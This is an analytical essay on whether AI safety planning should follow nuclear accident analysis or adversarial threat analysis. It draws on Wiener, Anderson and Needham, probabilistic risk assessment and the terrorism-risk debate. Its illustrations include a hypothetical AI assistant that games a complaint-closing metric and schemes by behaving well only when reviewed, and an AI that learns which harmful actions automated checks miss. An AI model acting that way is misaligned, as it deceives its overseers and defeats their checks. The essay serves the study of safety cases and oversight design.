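# Accident analysis, the nuclear design basis threat and the misaligned AI

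## Accidents, attacks and misaligned AI: the terms of the question

A nuclear power plant must survive both a burst cooling pipe and an attack by armed people. Engineers and regulators plan for these dangers with two separate analyses. For accidents, they postulate a design basis accident, such as a loss of coolant, and design the plant so that any release of radioactive material stays within acceptable limits. For attacks, they write a design basis threat (DBT), which describes the kind of attackers the site must be able to defeat, and they design its guards and barriers accordingly.

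Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also have to explain why their products are safe enough, and part of the danger may come from the AI system itself. A system may pursue aims its developers did not intend. If it can also notice the safeguards around it and look for ways past them, it resembles the attackers more than the pipe. Otherwise it is a piece of faulty engineering, which engineers have well-developed methods for handling. The two nuclear analyses make different assumptions about the danger, so a developer who borrows from them has to know which assumptions hold for the AI system.

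### Safety and security

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the intergovernmental body that publishes nuclear safety standards and guidance on nuclear security. Its *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines nuclear safety as proper operating conditions, the prevention of accidents and the mitigation of their consequences. It defines nuclear security as the prevention and detection of criminal or intentional unauthorised acts, and the response to them. An accident is an "unintended event", a category that includes operators' mistakes and equipment failures.

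The IAEA says there is "not an exact distinction" between safety and security. Security concerns intentional actions by people, while safety concerns harm from radiation "whatever the cause", which, read literally, includes harm done by a saboteur. The arrangements also overlap in practice, since a lock on a pump room keeps out both careless and hostile people. The 2022 glossary is an interim edition because the IAEA still has differences in usage to reconcile, particularly on the security side.

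Safety and security both use "defence in depth" to mean several layers of protection, one behind the other, but the IAEA describes the layers differently in each field. In safety, they are independent levels of protection that "would have to fail" before anyone comes to harm. In security, they "have to be overcome or circumvented". A valve may fail because of corrosion or a wrongly fitted part, but an intruder can walk around a fence that is in perfect working order.

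The two design bases differ in the same way. A design basis accident is an event, such as a broken pipe, and engineers can calculate what follows from it. The IAEA defines a design basis threat by the attributes and characteristics of potential adversaries, the people who might attempt theft or sabotage. Attackers can study the site before choosing their method, so planners start with a description of the attackers. As the IAEA's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)* explains, operators use that description to develop attack scenarios for their own facility.

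### Hazards, adversaries and insiders

A hazard is a source of possible harm, whether or not anyone intends the harm. In its glossary, the IAEA sorts hazards by where they arise. An internal hazard arises within the site boundary, from failures of things the operator controls, and an external hazard arises outside it. Neither category depends on whether the hazard reacts to the defences, and the glossary has no term for a hazard that does.

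An *adversarial hazard* is one whose behaviour depends on the safeguards against it and tends towards whatever defeats them. The *non-adversarial assumption* is that a hazard neither learns about the safeguards nor chooses its actions in response to them. This assumption is plainly true of earthquakes, since bracing a building does not make the ground shake harder or shift the shaking to the frequency at which the bracing is weakest.

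A hazard is adversarial if it responds to the safeguards, whether or not it involves malice or people. Bacteria that evolve resistance to an antibiotic have no malice, but they respond to a safeguard and tend towards what defeats it. Planners of radioactive waste repositories worry about what the IAEA calls "human intrusion", meaning activities such as mining or drilling that could disturb the buried waste. A drilling crew that does not know the repository exists is not an adversarial hazard, because it has no interest in defeating the repository's barriers.

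In the IAEA's usage, a *threat* is a postulated person or group with the motivation, intention and capability to commit a malicious act, and an *adversary* is someone who actually attempts one, though the agency notes that writers do not always keep to this distinction. An *insider* is a person with authorised access to a facility, its activities or its sensitive information who could commit or assist such an act. Most insiders are ordinary employees who wish no harm, and the IAEA reserves "insider adversary" for one who acts with awareness, intent and motivation. It also recognises unwitting insiders, who do not know that an adversary is exploiting them. A DBT uses "insider" in the narrower, hostile sense, for an adversary who already has authorised access, authority or knowledge inside the protected system.

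### Wiener's two devils

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, later revised), the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, distinguished between dangers that come from mere disorder and dangers that come from an opponent who plots. In *Progress and Entropy*, the second chapter of the revised text, he described the scientist as playing a game against disorganisation, and asked whether this opponent was a Manichaean devil or an Augustinian one. The Manichaeans held that evil is a power in its own right, at war with the good. Augustine, a former Manichaean, came to hold that evil is only the absence of good.

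Wiener's Manichaean devil is determined to win and will use any trick. He keeps his policy secret and changes it if his opponent shows signs of working it out. The Augustinian devil can also be very hard to understand, and uncovering him may take all our resources. But he is only "the measure of our own weakness", and once we have uncovered him he does not change his policy to confuse us again.

As a result, knowledge about accidents stays useful for longer than knowledge about attackers. A metallurgist who learns how a certain steel cracks under heat can publish the finding, and the steel will go on cracking in the same way. A guard commander who learns that intruders favour the north gate can use that knowledge only until the intruders find out he has it. Attackers can also study any improvement he makes to the gate, whereas the plant keeps the benefit of a repaired pipe.

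Wiener also thought that the two opponents demand different standards of performance. A research physicist can take his time and need not fear that nature will discover his methods, so his success depends on his best moments. A chess player's success depends on his worst moments, because an alert opponent will take advantage of any mistake. Wiener admitted that carelessness had ruined his chess, though he had done effective work in science. Defence against an adversary is like chess in this respect, since a defence that is strong almost everywhere is of little use if the adversary can look for the weak spots.

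He also compared the Manichaean devil to a poker player. Following the mathematician John von Neumann, he explained that a player bluffs partly to win the hand and partly to keep opponents from being certain that he won't bluff. Even an honest bet from such a player is therefore weaker evidence of a strong hand than it seems.

Wiener saw nature as an Augustinian devil, one that resists decoding but does not invent new ways to resist. He thought scientists were right to treat nature as an honourable enemy, but that this habit made them dupes of unprincipled people in war and politics. His passage does not explain how to tell this devil from one that deceives, which matters because a good enough deceiver would take care to look like disorder.

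It is also less clear where Wiener would have put a machine. Later in the chapter he praised an idea of W. Ross Ashby, who studied machines that learn. Ashby's idea was that a machine with a haphazard structure can come to look purposeful because its unstable arrangements pass away and the stable ones remain. Wiener went further and expected that, in the great majority of cases, a machine designed to avoid certain breakdowns would "look for purposes which it can fulfill". His speculation about the machines of the 1950s is not evidence about present AI systems, but it shows that he thought a machine could act as if it had a purpose without a designer giving it one.

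### Satan's computer and Murphy's

Computer scientists arrived at a similar contrast from a practical problem. *Programming Satan's Computer*, a 1995 paper by Ross Anderson and Roger Needham of Cambridge University, is about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify users and authenticate transactions. Anderson and Needham remarked that people routinely found bugs in well-known protocols years after publication, even though a protocol may consist of only two to five messages. Protocols were hard to get right because a hostile opponent could alter messages at will. In effect, the designer was programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Anderson and Needham contrasted this with the more common problem of programming Murphy's computer, named after the joke law that whatever can go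 wrong will. They hoped that lessons from the harder problem of programming Satan's computer would help with the easier one.

In his *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2001) distinguished reliable programs from secure ones. A reliable program has to work despite random errors, and engineers have built many critical applications that do. A secure program has to work while an intelligent adversary tries to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time, "again and again". The repetition matters as much as the timing, because random faults occasionally strike at the worst moment by chance, but an adversary can make that happen repeatedly.

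The protocols are good evidence that an opponent can make even a very small system hard to secure, and complexity alone does not explain their long record of bugs. More than a decade after the original paper, Anderson (2006) noted in *Satan's Computer, Revisited* that designers had struggled with protocols for twenty-five years and that bugs were still being found in exchanges of three to five messages.

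The analogy with AI is imperfect, though. An AI system that worked against its own safeguards would itself be the opponent, whereas in Anderson and Needham's problem the program has no aims of its own and the opponent is someone who interferes with its messages. Schneier did advise engineers to imagine an adversary inside the system, but as a way to find weaknesses.

### The safety case

Engineers in several industries write a *safety case* to decide whether a system is fit to use. The IAEA defines this as a body of argument and evidence that a facility or activity is safe, normally with a statement of how confident its writers are in the findings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It defines a safety case as an organised argument that uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for the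 setting in which it will operate.

Their definition has four components, which they illustrated with a sketch. The *objective* is what the developer has to show, which in the sketch is that the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. The *argument* links the evidence to that objective and starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe until someone makes a convincing case otherwise. The *evidence* includes test results and reports by outside experts who tried to make the system behave dangerously. The *scope* sets the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who has access. It also includes an allowance for later improvements in capability, beyond which the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues did not claim that a case with this content would be sound, even for the systems of the time.

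Their sketch argues that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. This argument does not depend on the system's aims, provided that the tests have measured its capabilities correctly. For more dangerous systems, they suggested, a developer could argue instead that safeguards work, or that the system will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Whether the hazard is adversarial then starts to matter, because a safeguard that stops random faults may not stop something that is looking for a way around it.

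Buhl and colleagues recount that safety cases emerged in industries such as energy and petrochemicals, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on whether following design rules was enough. They have since spread to other fields, including security, so the format can be used to analyse both accidents and attacks. Critics object that safety cases can give false assurance, because an adequate one is hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence on how well they work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

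### Misaligned AI and the question

A *misaligned AI* is an AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Suppose a shop trains an AI assistant to resolve customers' complaints, and counts a complaint as resolved when the assistant closes it. The assistant may then come to aim at closing complaints rather than helping customers, and close complaints it has not solved.

A misaligned AI is *scheming* when it hides its aims, or behaves well while someone is watching, so that it can pursue those aims later. The same assistant would be scheming if, to keep its job, it handled complaints properly whenever a manager was likely to read the transcripts, then went back to closing them unsolved when no one was checking. Scheming requires this purpose, so an assistant that did better on reviewed days only because those complaints were easier would be misaligned but not scheming.

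In Wiener's terms, the assistant that merely tries to raise its count of closed complaints may be an Augustinian devil, because once the shop sees what has gone wrong, it can change the measure and expect the correction to hold. The scheming assistant is a Manichaean devil. Only evidence can show how closely real AI systems resemble either.

The nuclear definitions also don't settle how to classify harm from a scheming AI system. The IAEA describes security in terms of intentional actions by people, which leaves out AI systems. It describes accidents as unintended events, but it is unclear whose intentions should count. The developer did not intend the harm, but the system may have, in whatever sense it intends anything. The term "insider" is also an awkward fit. An AI system given access to a company's code and records has something very like an insider's authorised access, but the IAEA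 uses the term only for individual people.

A nuclear operator can analyze accidents and attacks separately because the pipe that might fail and the attacker are different things. The operator maintains the pipe and keeps the attacker out. An AI developer may face both dangers in a single system, which it can't simply keep out because it built the system for people to use. If the system does respond to safeguards, a plan made only for accidents may rely on protections that the system learns to get past. Planning only for an attack may waste effort on imaginary plots and leave ordinary defects unrepaired if the system is merely faulty. The two methods can in principle be combined, and Anderson, in *Curriculum Vitae*, described security engineering as building systems to remain dependable "in the face of malice, error or mischance". But a developer still has to decide what each safeguard must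 withstand and what would count as evidence that it does. Which of the two analyses should its safety plan follow?

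## What accident analysis assumes about the hazard

Most nuclear power plants have a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), an estimate of accident risk that analysts make by listing accident sequences and multiplying the probabilities of the failures in each one. The multiplication gives the right answer only if the failures meet certain assumptions. Worn bearings and burst pipes roughly meet them, but failures caused by an opponent who knows the plant may not.

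### How the calculation works

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first PRA, the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), in 1975. The nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen led about 60 people, who spent three years on it and used two American plants as models. They had to estimate the risk because none of the fifty or so plants of this type had ever had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity. But pumps and valves had failed often enough to leave records, so the team estimated the probability of a rare accident from the probabilities of common faults.

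Analysts still work in much the same way. The IAEA's *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2024) is a current international guide to the method, which it calls probabilistic safety assessment. The analyst starts with an *initiating event*, which disturbs the plant and requires its safety systems to respond, such as a burst pipe or a loss of outside power. The IAEA advises analysts to look for these events in the records of their own plant and similar ones, and to include very rare events that could have serious consequences.

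The analyst then draws an *event tree*. It begins with the initiating event and splits at each safety system the plant needs to respond to it, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence, which ends in either a stable state or damage to the reactor core.

To find the probability of failure at each split, the analyst draws a *fault tree*. The tree starts with the failure of a whole system and works back to the faults that could produce it, such as a jammed valve, a motor out for repair or an operator's mistake. Rasmussen's team had meant to use only fault trees, but found them badly suited to describing how several safety systems affect one another, and added event trees to do that.

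The analyst reads the *minimal cut sets* off the fault tree. A cut set is a combination of faults that is enough to make the system fail, and it is minimal if removing any one of those faults would prevent the failure. When faults are rare, multiplying the probabilities within each minimal cut set and adding the results gives an accurate enough estimate of the probability that the system fails. Multiplying that estimate by the yearly frequency of the initiating event gives the accident frequency.

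Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once every five years and then relies on three backup pumps, any one of which can cool the reactor. A pump fails if its motor does not start, which happens 6 times in 1,000 demands, or if its valve stays shut, which happens 4 times in 1,000. Each pump therefore fails about once in 100 demands. Cooling fails only if every pump has one fault or the other. This gives eight minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults that cause the accident, one of which is the failure of all three motors. Their probabilities add up to one in a million. Since the pumps are needed once every five years, the expected frequency of this accident is once in five million years.

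Rasmussen's team analyzed thousands of possible accident paths and estimated that a reactor would have one core melt per 20,000 years of operation. They expected the most likely core melt to kill nobody. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the NRC's short history of the project, recounts that critics attacked the work so fiercely that the commission disavowed the study's executive summary. A review group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and thought the team had greatly understated the margins of error. The method regained its standing only after the major reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

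### Failures with a shared cause

The one-in-a-million figure assumes that the pumps fail independently. In a *common-cause failure*, several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. If a single cable carries the start signal to all three pumps, the cable is a minimal cut set by itself. A cable that fails once in 10,000 demands is far more reliable than any of the pumps, but it still makes the loss of cooling about 100 times more likely.

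An analyst can see a shared cable on the drawings. It is harder to see that one technician adjusted all three valves wrongly, or that the motors came from the same bad batch. The IAEA therefore recommends that analysts put shared equipment into the fault tree explicitly and estimate failures due to similar components separately. A simple way to do this is the *beta-factor model*. It treats a fixed fraction of each component's failures, beta (β), as having a cause that disables all the similar components too. If each of the three pumps fails with probability *p*, the chance of losing all three is roughly

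β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)³.

With *p* at one in 100 and β at 5%, the result is about 5 in 10,000, roughly 500 times the figure for independent pumps. The expected frequency of the accident is now once in 10,000 years. Nearly all of the risk comes from the shared cause, so a fourth pump of the same kind would hardly help, though one of a different design might.

Rasmussen's team considered shared causes the most uncertain area of their NRC study. At first there seemed to be too many interactions to check, but the team believed it had ruled out the vast majority as insignificant and examined the rest. This belief had some support, since earlier analysts had often predicted far fewer system failures than plants actually had, while the team's estimates closely matched experience where measurements existed. The IAEA still notes that dependent failures have often been among the largest contributors to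 the risk of core damage.

Suppose an opponent knows a weakness common to all three pumps and can exploit it when he likes. He chooses an occasion when the weakness matters, so the pumps fail nearly every time he tries. Setting β to 100%, so that every failure is shared, would still give a probability of only one in 100, because the model uses the pumps' failure rate on ordinary demands, and the weakness did not matter on most of those. The risk from the opponent depends on how often he tries, which the maintenance records do not show.

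### Four assumptions

The pump example illustrates four assumptions, which together make up the non-adversarial assumption. One is that failures do not depend on the analysis. A pump is no more likely to fail because someone has calculated its failure rate. If the analysis has any effect, it usually helps, because the operator repairs what the analyst finds. But a saboteur could also use a list of minimal cut sets to choose which parts to disable together. This is presumably why the IAEA notes that a PRA is sensitive information, even though its guide is about accidents.

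PRA also assumes that the dependence between failures is fixed and that analysts can estimate it. The 5% in the example depends on how the pumps are designed and maintained, so records from similar plants are a reasonable guide to it. But an opponent can create a new dependence, for instance by sending the same false instruction to three technicians who have never met.

Analysts also take past frequencies as a guide to future ones. The IAEA wants the figures for frequent initiating events to agree with operating experience, which is sensible for pipes that corrode at about the same rate from decade to decade. The assumption is only approximate even for accidents. Rasmussen's team warned against multiplying their result by 1,000 to predict the risk from 1,000 reactors in 2000, because they expected later reactors to be safer. That kind of change is gradual, but the risk of attack on a plant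 can change in a day if someone discovers a way in.

Finally, accident analysis assumes that the hazard does not search for gaps. Analysts may leave minor initiating events out of the model to keep it manageable, since a random hazard will seldom produce them. Rasmussen's team admitted that they could not prove they had considered every accident sequence, but thought it unlikely that a missing one would change the overall risk much. This reasoning is good for accidents, but an opponent may prefer a sequence that the analysts left out, because the plant is less likely to be prepared for it.

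### Why analysts left sabotage out

The people who developed PRA knew that sabotage did not fit the method. Many people had asked Rasmussen's team to examine it, but according to the NRC study, the team could not cover it completely because "no convincing way could be found" to estimate its probability. The team believed that a saboteur would find it difficult to cause an accident with large public consequences, but this was a judgment, made without the kind of calculation they had done for pumps and pipes.

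About a decade later, in a review of the state of PRA, the NRC gave the same explanation. It had long recognised the threat of sabotage but dealt with it elsewhere, and nobody had estimated the risk, mainly because it was hard to quantify how often attacks would occur. Uncertainty alone can't have been the reason, because in the same review the NRC accepted earthquakes as a proper subject for PRA, although it thought the plausible range for the frequency of core melts they cause might span a factor of 100 to 1,000. For earthquakes, an analyst can at least start from geology and past events, even though the data on very large ones may be poor.

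The IAEA guide of 2024 still excludes hazards from malicious acts, but it includes hazards that people cause by accident, such as an aircraft crash. The analysis therefore covers a plane that hits the plant because its engine failed, but not one that someone steers into the plant, though the damage might be identical. The IAEA covers initiating events "of malicious origin" in its security guidance, where engineers reuse fault trees to find the equipment that a saboteur would have to reach.

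At least one study did estimate core-melt frequencies from sabotage and tampering. Andrews, Tabatabai and colleagues (1986), working for the NRC at Pacific Northwest Laboratory, used the estimates to rank changes to plant design and operation. Such a ranking can be useful even if every frequency is wrong, provided the order is right. But the order may change if saboteurs respond to an improvement by choosing another target. Gerald Brown and Tony Cox later made this difficulty central to their critique of PRA for terrorism. Estimating the frequency of sabotage therefore requires an account of how saboteurs choose targets.

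### When someone lines up the holes

The psychologist James Reason's *Swiss cheese model* describes how accidents get past several defences. Each defence is a slice of cheese with holes in it. Some holes are mistakes by people on the spot, such as a skipped check, and others are older weaknesses, such as poor training or an awkward design, that can go unnoticed for years. The holes open, close and move about, and an accident happens when they briefly line up, leaving a straight path through every slice.

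If each of three slices has holes over one hundredth of its area, in unrelated places, a random line passes through all three one time in a million. This is the same calculation as for the independent pumps. An opponent does not have to wait for the holes to line up. If he is an insider, he might hold one open by leaving a door unlocked. Or he might go through a hole in the first slice, look around and walk along to a hole in the second, so the holes never need to line up.

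Suppose he can keep trying at each slice until he gets through, with a one-in-100 chance each time. On average he needs 100 tries per slice, or 300 for all three, instead of a million. A fourth slice would make the random accident 100 times rarer, but he would need only about another 100 tries.

This calculation favors the opponent because it assumes he can fail any number of times without being noticed. If guards catch him after ten tries, he has about a 90% chance of never getting past even the first slice. Extra layers can therefore be worth having against an opponent, but much of their value depends on whether someone is watching them. Reason's advice to look for old weaknesses before they cause an accident still applies, because closing a hole stops both accidents and intruders.

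### Triton

In 2017, engineers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia found malicious software, now known as Triton, in the plant's safety controllers. These are computers, separate from the ones that run the plant, that shut the process down if conditions such as pressure or temperature become dangerous. The engineers found the software because, in August, some of the controllers detected an inconsistency between their redundant processors and shut the process down. No injuries were reported. The security company FireEye, which made the case public that December, thought the attackers had been trying to gain the ability to cause physical damage and had triggered the shutdown by mistake. According to later accounts, a similar shutdown in June had been mistaken for an ordinary fault.

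Engineers rate safety controllers by the probability that they will fail when the plant needs them, and estimate that probability largely from the random failure rates of the hardware. In the Triton attack, the attackers deliberately targeted the safety controller itself, and engineers cannot estimate how often that will happen from records of hardware failures.

The case also gives some support to ordinary safety engineering, because the controllers responded as they were designed to respond to any internal fault, whatever its origin. But on FireEye's account, the plant escaped partly because the attackers made a mistake that they might not repeat.

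IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in industries such as chemicals and oil refining, had already changed when Triton was discovered in 2017. The first edition, of 2003, did not require a security risk assessment. The second, of 2016, requires one that covers deliberate attacks as well as mistakes. Triton is not good evidence that such assessments fail, since the plant may well have installed its controllers before the second edition existed. Under the standard, the assessor has to give the likelihood of an attack as well as its consequences, and so faces the same problem that Rasmussen's team could not solve.

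### The reply from safety engineering

A safety engineer could fairly object that the field has long dealt with more than broken parts. Khlaaf and Myers West make a version of this objection about AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. They argue that AI systems fail unpredictably and in ways that people don't, so their risks "fall firmly within the scope of traditional risk frameworks". They accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of replacing proven methods with weaker ones.

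The IAEA guide supports much of this. Besides shared equipment and similar components, it covers physical knock-on effects, such as a burst pipe that strikes nearby equipment, and human errors that disable several systems. Analysts adjust the probability of a human error for stress, time pressure and training, and check whether one mistake makes the next more likely. The IAEA also accepts that standard statistical methods have limited use for software, and that the industry has yet to establish a recognised practice for assessing the reliability of software modules.

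In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on the same tradition to criticise safety cases for AI. They say these cases tend to argue that a finished system is safe because its developers cannot find anything wrong with it. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they don't crash in tests. They sketch, as a case study, a safety argument that treats deceptive alignment, a close relative of scheming, as a hazardous event. A safety engineer can therefore list a scheming AI as a hazard. Not all safety engineers think in terms of broken parts, either. Nancy Leveson, for example, analyses accidents as failures to control a whole system.

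The reply leaves out the fact that the causes of failure in a PRA are not aimed at defeating the safeguards. The operators in these models are trying to keep the plant safe, and they make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed. An insider, by contrast, may time a deliberate "mistake" to do the most damage. Similarly, operating experience with software shows how often ordinary use triggers a bug, but not how often an adversary like Schneier's would trigger it. Feakins and colleagues themselves observe that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, despite efforts to integrate them.

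An AI system's work might pass through three automatic checks, each of which missed one in 100 harmful actions during testing. If the harmful actions are accidents, an engineer needs to know how often the checks miss the same actions and whether the tests resembled ordinary use, and accident analysis has good methods for investigating both. But if the system can discover what the checks miss and choose its actions accordingly, the one-in-100 rate was measured on a mix of harmful actions that the system has no reason to reproduce.

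## Why risk estimates change when the hazard can respond

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government had to divide its protective spending among ports, airports, power lines and thousands of other possible targets. National laboratories proposed probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which engineers had developed for reactors, and the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) relied on it heavily. Over the following decade, risk analysts argued about whether PRA was suitable for analysing an opponent who chooses his target. Both sides accepted that terrorists adapt, but they disagreed about whether an analyst can still put a useful probability on what they will do.

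### One formula for floods and terrorists

A common formula in the department's work was

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence.

Threat is the probability that someone attacks. Vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if it happens, and consequence is the loss if it succeeds. If a port has a 1% chance of an attack this year, half of such attacks would succeed, and a success would cost $200 million, the risk is $1 million a year.

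The formula works well for floods. The threat is the yearly chance that the river reaches a certain flow, the vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails at that flow, and the consequence is the damage. Engineers can estimate all three from river records, soil studies and past losses. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) judged the department's models of natural hazards to be near the state of the art. But it concluded that multiplying the factors was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because the factors depend on one another in that case.

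The council, which advises the US government on science, thought that analysts could in principle allow for some of this dependence by estimating each factor conditionally on the others. It considered feedback, where a choice that changes one factor also changes the rest, a harder problem. Even floods involve some feedback, since a better levee encourages people to build behind it. But the levee does not make the river rise, whereas a better fence at one port may send attackers to another. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Homeland Security’s Risk Assessment Methodology* also attributed the slow progress of risk analysis in this field to adaptation, along with the shortage of historical data.

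The argument had begun over a narrower assessment that the department produced in 2006, which covered the risk from 28 biological agents that terrorists might release. The department used an event tree, the branching diagram of accident analysis, and asked experts for the probability of each branch. Some branches were the terrorists' own decisions, such as which agent to use.

A committee of the National Research Council reviewed this assessment and, in 2008, advised the department not to use it. The committee criticised mathematical errors and needless complexity, but its main objection was that the probability of a terrorist's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". In its view, analysts should start with what the terrorists want, what resources they have and what they can see of the defences, then work out which attack would suit them. The committee also rejected the assessment's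 treatment of repeated attacks, because it believed that every assumption in the model would change after a first attack and the earlier analysis would no longer apply.

Cox (2008) added in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that the formula is a poor guide to spending even if the numbers are right. The target with the highest risk may be very expensive to protect, while a cheap repair elsewhere would save more lives. The risks to different targets also can't simply be added together. If an island has two bridges, losing either is a nuisance, but losing both cuts the island off, and scoring each bridge separately misses this.

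### The case for probabilities

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the department's approach. They treated a probability as a measure of someone's belief, so an analyst can assign one to a terrorist's actions as well as to a pump's failure. Governments already act on such beliefs, and Ezell and colleagues argued that numbers express them more clearly than words.

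An American intelligence estimate of 1951 called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". When the State Department asked what this meant, Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, gave odds of 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The State Department had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues what odds they had meant when they agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 80 to 20 in favour of an attack to 80 to 20 against.

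Ezell and colleagues also addressed adaptation, proposing that analysts estimate probabilities from today's defences and today's terrorists, then revise them whenever the defences change. For instance, if airliners carry equipment against shoulder-fired missiles, terrorists may lose interest in those missiles, and the analyst should lower the probability of such an attack. They saw "no fundamental difference" between terrorism and earthquakes in this respect, because all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows. They admitted that it is nearly impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence or changed their plans because of it, so they suggested showing decision makers both the original and revised estimates.

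The two sides disagreed less than this exchange suggests. Ezell and colleagues thought the committee had rejected event trees, but it had recommended exploring other models "in addition to" them. Ezell and colleagues also wanted analysts to use several methods, including game theory. They had a reasonable worry about the committee's alternative. As they described it, it assumes that a terrorist always makes the choice that best serves his aims, but real terrorists may be confused, badly informed or attached to a favourite method.

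The formula is also hard to fault mathematically. Multiplying the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds if attempted, and by the average loss if it succeeds, gives the expected loss from a single possible attack, whether or not the attacker is intelligent. But analysts may be unable to estimate these numbers, and the estimates may stop being accurate once the defender acts on them.

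### Estimates that defeat or fulfil themselves

Brown and Cox (2011) give several small invented examples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. In one, the defender's experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker knows the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably would not work, so he carries out the third. The estimate is *self-defeating* because the two attacks that the experts thought most likely now have no chance of happening.

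Another attacker has no idea which attack would work, so he trusts the experts and tries the one they think is most likely to succeed. Their estimate is *self-fulfilling*, and would have been just as accurate if they had ranked the attacks by drawing lots. Both attackers might read the same report, so the defender can't tell from the report alone which of them he faces.

A defender could escape both problems by keeping the estimates secret, but secrecy helps less against Brown and Cox's patient attacker, who waits until his chance of success reaches a level he has chosen. Suppose a warehouse is well guarded on nine days out of ten, when an intruder has a 10% chance of getting in. On the other days it is short-staffed, and his chance is 90%. In tests on random days, intruders will get in 18% of the time. An attacker who can recognise the short-staffed days and waits for one will get in 90%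 of the time, after an average wait of ten days. The defender should therefore use 90% as the vulnerability in the formula for this attacker, but cannot get that figure from the tests without knowing something about how he chooses his day.

Past attacks can mislead for the same reason. Brown and Cox invented a record of about 2,100 attacks, in which attacks of type A had succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%. A defender who could afford to strengthen one defence would naturally choose the defence against A. But the record mixes elite attackers with ordinary ones:

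| Attackers | Success rate of A | Success rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 50% (500 of 1,000) | 91% (10 of 11) |
| Ordinary | 5% (5 of 100) | 10% (100 of 1,000) |
| All | 46% (505 of 1,100) | 11% (110 of 1,011) |

B is the easier attack for both groups. It looks harder overall only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts at it, an instance of Simpson's paradox. If stronger defences against A push everyone towards B, each group's success rate will roughly double. But elite attackers tried A 1,000 times and B only 11 times, which is odd if B is so much easier. Perhaps A does more damage, in which case strengthening the defence against it might still be right.

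Ezell and a co-author complained in a letter that toy examples prove little about real terrorism, and that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know. In their reply, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox pointed out that one counterexample, however small, is enough to refute a general claim. They also argued that analysts cannot account for knowledge they do not have. An analyst may know that terrorists study their targets without knowing what they found.

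They are right about the logic, but a counterexample does not show how often the formula misleads people in practice. They also relied on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research to claim that experts predict political and military events slightly worse than random guessing. In Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments, some people forecast such events much better than chance.

Their reply also cites a military project to predict international crises, which aimed for 80% accuracy. Its evaluator found that crude models could come close to this target largely by predicting that nothing would change. These models missed every outbreak and every end of a conflict. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster will notice when an opponent changes behaviour, which is when the defender most needs the forecast.

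### Two targets and one budget

In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can attempt plan A or plan B, but not both, and he doesn't need to know anything about the defender's analysis. At the start, everyone agrees that A has a 30% chance of working and B a 60% chance. The attacker only wants his attack to succeed, so he will choose whichever plan looks more likely to work.

An attacker can choose between two targets, A and B. A successful attack on an unprotected target kills 1 million people. The defender can guard one target heavily, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or split the budget between the two, which cuts the deaths to 200,000 at either target. A conventional analyst would expect the attacker to choose B, because an attack there is twice as likely to succeed as one on A, and would therefore advise the defender to guard B.

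Now suppose the attacker can find out for certain, before he acts, whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case he uses it. Otherwise he uses A, which still has a 30% chance of working. Without any defence, the expected loss is 600,000 lives from B and 120,000 from A, or 720,000 in total. Guarding B saves 900,000 lives whenever he uses B, an average of 540,000. Splitting the budget saves 800,000 lives whenever either attack would otherwise succeed, which is 72% of the time, for an average of 576,000. The conventional advice to guard B is now the worse choice, even though the estimated chances of both plans are correct.

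In a further case, the attacker can find out whether each plan will work. Brown and Cox assume that he chooses A if both will. He then attacks A 30% of the time and B 42% of the time, and stays at home the other 28%. They did not publish the expected losses for all these cases, but the following figures come from multiplying out their numbers:

| Defence | Attacker learns nothing useful | Attacker learns whether B works | Attacker learns whether each works |
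|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| Guard A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Guard B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Guarding B is best if the attacker learns nothing that would change his choice. For example, if the most he could discover was that B's chance was really 40% or 80%, and A's 25% or 35%, he would choose B whatever he found, so the defender could ignore that research.

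If the defender does not know which column applies, Brown and Cox recommend *robust* choice, which means comparing the worst result of each option. The worst result is 342,000 deaths for guarding B and 144,000 for splitting. Splitting is therefore the *minimax* choice, the one with the smallest maximum loss. However, if the attacker has learned nothing, splitting results in 60,000 more deaths than guarding B.

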